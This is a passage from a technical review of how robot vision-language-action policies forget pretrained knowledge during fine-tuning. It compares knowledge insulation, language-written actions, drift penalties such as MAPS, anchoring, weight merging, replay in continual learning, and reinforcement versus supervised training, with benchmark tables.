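f is the action head's prediction, and the tokens include text and compressed movements. The two networks interact only through attention, where the head's queries Q are compared with the backbone's keys K to weight the backbone's values V. Knowledge insulation replaces K and V with sg(K) and sg(V). The function sg returns its input unchanged, but training treats the result as a constant. The head can therefore use what the backbone computes without the head's loss changing the backbone's weights. Since the two parts of the loss now train separate weights, α can be 1. The head also can't attend to the discrete action tokens, which would reveal the actions it has to predict.

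After training, the robot uses only the continuous head, which makes it faster. π0-FAST, a version that generates action tokens, needs about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement and took twice as long to clear a table.

On the table-clearing task, Driess and colleagues found that ordinary π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated policy to reach a similar level of performance. Insulation requires about 20% more compute in training, but the faster learning more than makes up for it. The insulated policy also followed instructions better than π0. A version without the gradient block could follow instructions well too when its backbone also trained on general images and text. These general data were especially important for objects missing from the robot data.

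The gains varied across benchmarks. On the real-robot benchmark DROID, the insulated policy scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with an uncertainty of 0.09. On LIBERO-10, a suite of long simulated tasks, the insulated policy scored 85.8%, compared with 94.5% for OpenVLA-OFT. Most of the other real-robot results come from only ten attempts per task. The insulated policy also ignores some instructions, which Driess and colleagues suspect is due to correlations in the training data. If a scene nearly always appears with the same task, the policy can predict the action from the image alone and ignore the instruction, even when the backbone's knowledge of language is protected.

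### Actions written as language

Hancock and colleagues wrote robot movements in words and numbers, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters", so the model didn't need a new output head. They used Google's Gemini to relabel existing robot recordings with a subtask, a rough plan of motion and the exact commands. They then trained Gemma 3, an image-and-text model with 12 billion parameters, to write all three in order, updating only the LoRA weights.

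To separate the effect of LoRA from that of the wording, they trained another version the same way but replaced the digits in the commands with ten rarely used tokens. The scores below are from tests of image understanding.

| Model | Text in photographs | Science diagrams | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma 3 | 68.9 | 78.5 | 55.1 |
| Actions in ordinary language | 64.9 | 74.0 | 58.3 |
| Actions with rare tokens | 64.2 | 74.1 | 41.8 |

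The ordinary-language version kept at least 85% of the original score on all twelve tests. The rare-token version did about as well on most of them, so LoRA accounts for most of the preserved knowledge. The wording mattered more when the robot had to use that knowledge. When told to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character missing from the robot data, the ordinary-language version succeeded in 60% of 30 attempts and the rare-token version in 30%. Retaining a fact in the backbone evidently doesn't guarantee that it affects the robot's movements.

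LoRA doesn't always prevent forgetting. Dalal and colleagues also used LoRA, at rank 64, in the set-up where ordinary cloning erased 94% of GQA accuracy. Their backbone had only half a billion parameters and received gradients from a continuous action head. Either difference could explain the worse forgetting, and no experiment has varied them separately.

Writing actions as text is also slow, taking a median of 6.1 seconds per cycle of action generation. A separate Gemini model had to check when each subtask was complete. The robot could move its gripper in any direction but not rotate it, which rules out most delicate work. On the simplest pick-up tasks, OpenVLA still did best, probably because it had trained on far more robot data.

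### Limits on drift

A gentler alternative to freezing penalises a network for moving away from its original weights, θ₀. The standard form is:

L = L_task + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

In *MAPS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that one value of λ can't suit every part of a robot policy. They first froze different parts of MiniVLA-OFT, a small policy with two vision encoders. One encoder, DINOv2, captures geometry and depth well. The table gives percentage success rates on simulated tasks, including versions with new scenes and objects.

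| What could change | Familiar tasks | New scenes and objects |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13.5 | 8.9 |
| Everything except the language layers | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Everything except DINOv2 | 30.5 | 33.6 |
| Everything, with the same limit on drift throughout | 26.5 | 13.6 |
| Everything, with limits that vary by layer (MAPS) | 30.0 | 35.8 |

MAPS holds the early vision layers close to their original weights and relaxes the limit steadily until the last language layers can move freely. When a training step conflicts with staying near the original, MAPS pulls the layer part of the way back:

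θ ← θ̃ − λₖ r(θ̃ − θ₀)

Here θ̃ is the layer's weights after the ordinary step, λₖ is the strength for layer k, and r is the fraction of the new distance that the step added. If the step moves a layer from a distance of 1.00 to 1.25, r is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. The layer then returns to 1.00 if λₖ = 1, or to 1.125 if λₖ = 0.5.

On a real Franka robot arm, MAPS raised success from 22.5% to 52.5% when objects or colours changed. It also raised success on the original tasks from 40.0% to 72.5%, so the benefit may come partly from better learning with only 600 demonstrations. In LIBERO, average gains on new tasks ranged from 0.5 to 4.75 points, and no version exceeded 7% success. In the table, MAPS is barely better than freezing DINOv2 alone. However, the best part to freeze differed between benchmarks, and MAPS removes the need to guess.

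Dalal and colleagues penalised changes in the backbone's features instead of its weights. Their method, anchoring, runs a frozen copy of the backbone alongside the one in training and penalises differences between their features at every layer. They also added a task, alignment, in which the backbone predicts the main direction of the demonstrated movement by choosing one of six words, such as "left" or "up". With both additions, the model kept about 65% of its GQA accuracy.

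They also compared several remedies on the same small backbone. The scores below are average success rates in percent under the changes in LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus.

| Training method | LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 61.0 | 85.1 |
| Frozen backbone | 43.1 | 59.9 |
| Knowledge insulation with general data | 48.5 | 72.4 |
| MAPS | 64.9 | 86.3 |
| Anchoring | 68.1 | 87.3 |
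| Anchoring and alignment | 71.9 | 90.3 |

Freezing the backbone preserves all the original knowledge and gives the worst policy, though it doesn't fail completely as it did on Physical Intelligence's robots. The poor result for insulation is hard to interpret because Dalal and colleagues rebuilt the method for a much smaller model. Their version scored 53.6% on reworded instructions, compared with 91.1% for ordinary cloning, which is the opposite of what Driess and colleagues found.

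Alignment helped only when the direction words matched the movements. Shuffling the six directions, so that "right" might label a forward movement, lowered the LIBERO-PRO score to 61.4% and removed nearly all the benefit of anchoring as well. On the mug test, a larger model with both additions picked up the pink mug every time but placed it on the plate in only 40% of attempts. The remaining failures came from handling a new layout of objects.

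### Merging weights afterwards

If training has already damaged the backbone, engineers can try to combine its weights with the original ones. Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, developed such a method. For each layer, they subtract the original weights from the robot policy's weights and split the difference into separate components by singular value decomposition. The merged layer is:

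θ_merged = θ_original + Σ αₖσₖuₖvₖᵀ

Each term σₖuₖvₖᵀ is one component of the change, and αₖ sets how much of it to keep, from none (0) to all (1). Training adjusts only the αₖ. The loss falls as the merged model's image descriptions get closer to PaliGemma's and its actions get closer to the robot policy's.

The table shows results with π0.5, a successor to π0. VQAv2 is a set of questions about photographs, and the other columns give success rates in percent on three LIBERO suites.

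| Model | VQAv2 | Spatial | Goal | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | 8.2 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 96.0 |
| Merged, one coefficient per layer | 38.2 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Merged, one coefficient per component | 48.7 | 89.3 | 88.1 | 93.3 |

Merging restored most of the lost accuracy with little loss of success on the robot tasks. When Aissi and colleagues simply averaged PaliGemma and π0-FAST, the result scored 21.7 on VQAv2 and completed no robot tasks. Even the full method worked less well for π0-FAST, whose VQAv2 score rose from 9.9 to 28.9 while its success rates fell by about nine points.

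π0.5 had trained on general images and text as well as robot data, so its score of 8.2 also shows that continued training can leave large losses. The merged model's robot tests used the same benchmark as the action data for fitting the coefficients. Standard LIBERO tasks also need little general knowledge, and policies can often complete them while ignoring the instruction. It's therefore unclear whether the recovered knowledge would help the robot in an unfamiliar situation.

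### When old robot tasks survive

π0.5 could forget how to answer questions about photographs and still complete about nine in ten robot tasks. Studies of continual learning, in which a policy learns one task after another, usually measure only whether it can still do the earlier robot tasks. Their results can look much more encouraging.

Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, trained policies on ten LIBERO tasks in sequence. They measured forgetting as the average drop in a task's success rate after the policy trains on later tasks. If success is 90% just after learning a task and then 80% and 70% after the next two, forgetting is 0.15. A negative value means that later training raised success rates on earlier tasks.

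Experience replay mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training data. With 1,000 stored examples per task, about 20% of the data, forgetting averaged −0.016 for π0 and 0.027 for GR00T N1.5, compared with 0.245 for a small transformer without pretraining. The paper's introduction mentions zero forgetting with as little as 2% of the data, but in its results at that level, forgetting is typically between 0.1 and 0.2 for the pretrained policies and between 0.4 and 0.5 for the small ones.

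This resistance to forgetting depends on replay. Without replay, forgetting on LIBERO-Object was 0.696 for π0 and 0.752 for GR00T. *RECALL* (2026) reports the same dependence for policies trained on newly collected recoveries from failure. Training on the new data alone made performance on the old tasks collapse, while training on a mixture of old and new data kept the success rate on those tasks at 95.6%.

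With 20% replay, π0's architecture forgot almost nothing even when it started from random weights, but its average success was 65.5%, compared with 86.3% for the fully pretrained version. At this replay level, pretraining mainly helped the policy learn the tasks, and its protection against forgetting became clearer with fewer stored examples. Pretrained π0 also quickly recovered knowledge that seemed lost. When Liu and colleagues retrained it on an old task after severe forgetting, it regained its best performance in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, while the small transformer needed 33% to 187%.

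A model that can still do its old tasks in familiar conditions may not be able to do them in others. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) repeated the π0 experiment with 20% replay and also tested the old tasks under LIBERO-Plus's changed conditions.

| Suite | Forgetting, original conditions | Forgetting, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.026 | 0.40 |
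| Object | −0.005 | 0.48 |
| Goal | −0.017 | 0.42 |
| LIBERO-10 | −0.036 | 0.16 |

Under changed conditions, success often fell to nearly zero after one or two more tasks. The smaller figure for LIBERO-10 probably reflects lower initial success, since success was also low there afterwards. The stored examples all came from the original conditions, so replaying them did not train the policy to stay robust to other conditions.

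Ruiz and colleagues then fitted a linear model to predict the positions of the gripper and the object from the network's features. The model failed when the conditions changed, but refitting it under the new conditions recovered much of the information. The features still contained useful information, but in a form that the policy could no longer use. This may also be why Liu and colleagues could restore old skills so quickly.

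### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised training

Most of these robot policies learn by copying demonstrations, but learning from rewards may do less damage to the pretrained knowledge. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods by training a three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and OpenVLA on picking up a can. One group of models learned to reproduce supplied answers or actions. The other learned with GRPO from a reward for success, without a penalty for moving away from the original model.

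They trained dozens of models with different settings so they could compare how much models forgot at the same level of new skill. The models trained with rewards kept nearly all their earlier performance, while those trained on supplied answers lost more as they improved on the new task. The tests of earlier abilities covered general knowledge, reasoning and programming for Qwen, but only opening and closing drawers for OpenVLA, so they did not measure whether OpenVLA kept its general knowledge.

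Their explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and online learning tends to find one close to what the model already does. Suppose a model takes route A to the red key with probability 0.3, route B with 0.1 and a dead end with 0.6. The closest policy that always succeeds drops the dead end and keeps routes A and B in the same proportion, at 0.75 and 0.25. Its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old policy is 0.92. If every demonstration uses route B, imitation pushes the probability of route B towards 1, and a policy that always takes route B has a KL divergence of 2.30 from the old one. For a simplified setting with success-or-failure rewards, Shenfeld and colleagues proved that policy-gradient training converges to the successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the original.

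To test the explanation, they trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, counting any digit of the right parity as a correct answer. The KL divergence between the old and new policies on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites only the 96% figure.

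Supervised training on answers chosen to stay as close as possible to the original network caused even less forgetting than training with rewards did. In the science task, reinforcing only the model's own correct answers worked about as well as GRPO, so learning from mistakes wasn't essential. The benefit came from training on answers the model was already likely to give. Writing robot actions in ordinary language could reduce forgetting for the same reason, since Gemma 3 assigned those actions far higher probability than rare tokens before any robot training. But the policies trained with the two action formats kept similar amounts of general knowledge, perhaps because LoRA limited forgetting in both.

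In robotics, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) combines online reinforcement learning with LoRA and describes vision-language-action models trained this way as "natural continual learners". Newer evidence from image-and-text models is less favourable. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on a sequence of five recent tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, and found that both reinforcement learning and supervised training caused catastrophic forgetting. They note that earlier comparisons often used a narrow range of tasks or old datasets that the models might have seen in pretraining.

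They also dispute the use of KL divergence on the new task as a guide. Two policies can agree on navigation problems and differ on medical ones, so the divergence that matters is the one on the old tasks. They proved this bound on the loss of reward on an old task:

loss ≤ B√(HD/2)

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 200 tokens, D would have to be at most 0.0001 to guarantee a loss of no more than 0.1. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, GRPO's usual KL penalty, which uses only new-task data, didn't reduce forgetting and made the new tasks harder to learn.

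The same kind of penalty was essential for Video PreTraining (VPT), an agent that first learned to play Minecraft by imitating people. According to *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when VPT's developers removed the penalty from reinforcement learning, performance collapsed after some initial progress. The two results are compatible if the penalty works only when old and new situations are similar. VPT played Minecraft throughout, whereas Luo and colleagues' models moved from medical questions to navigation.
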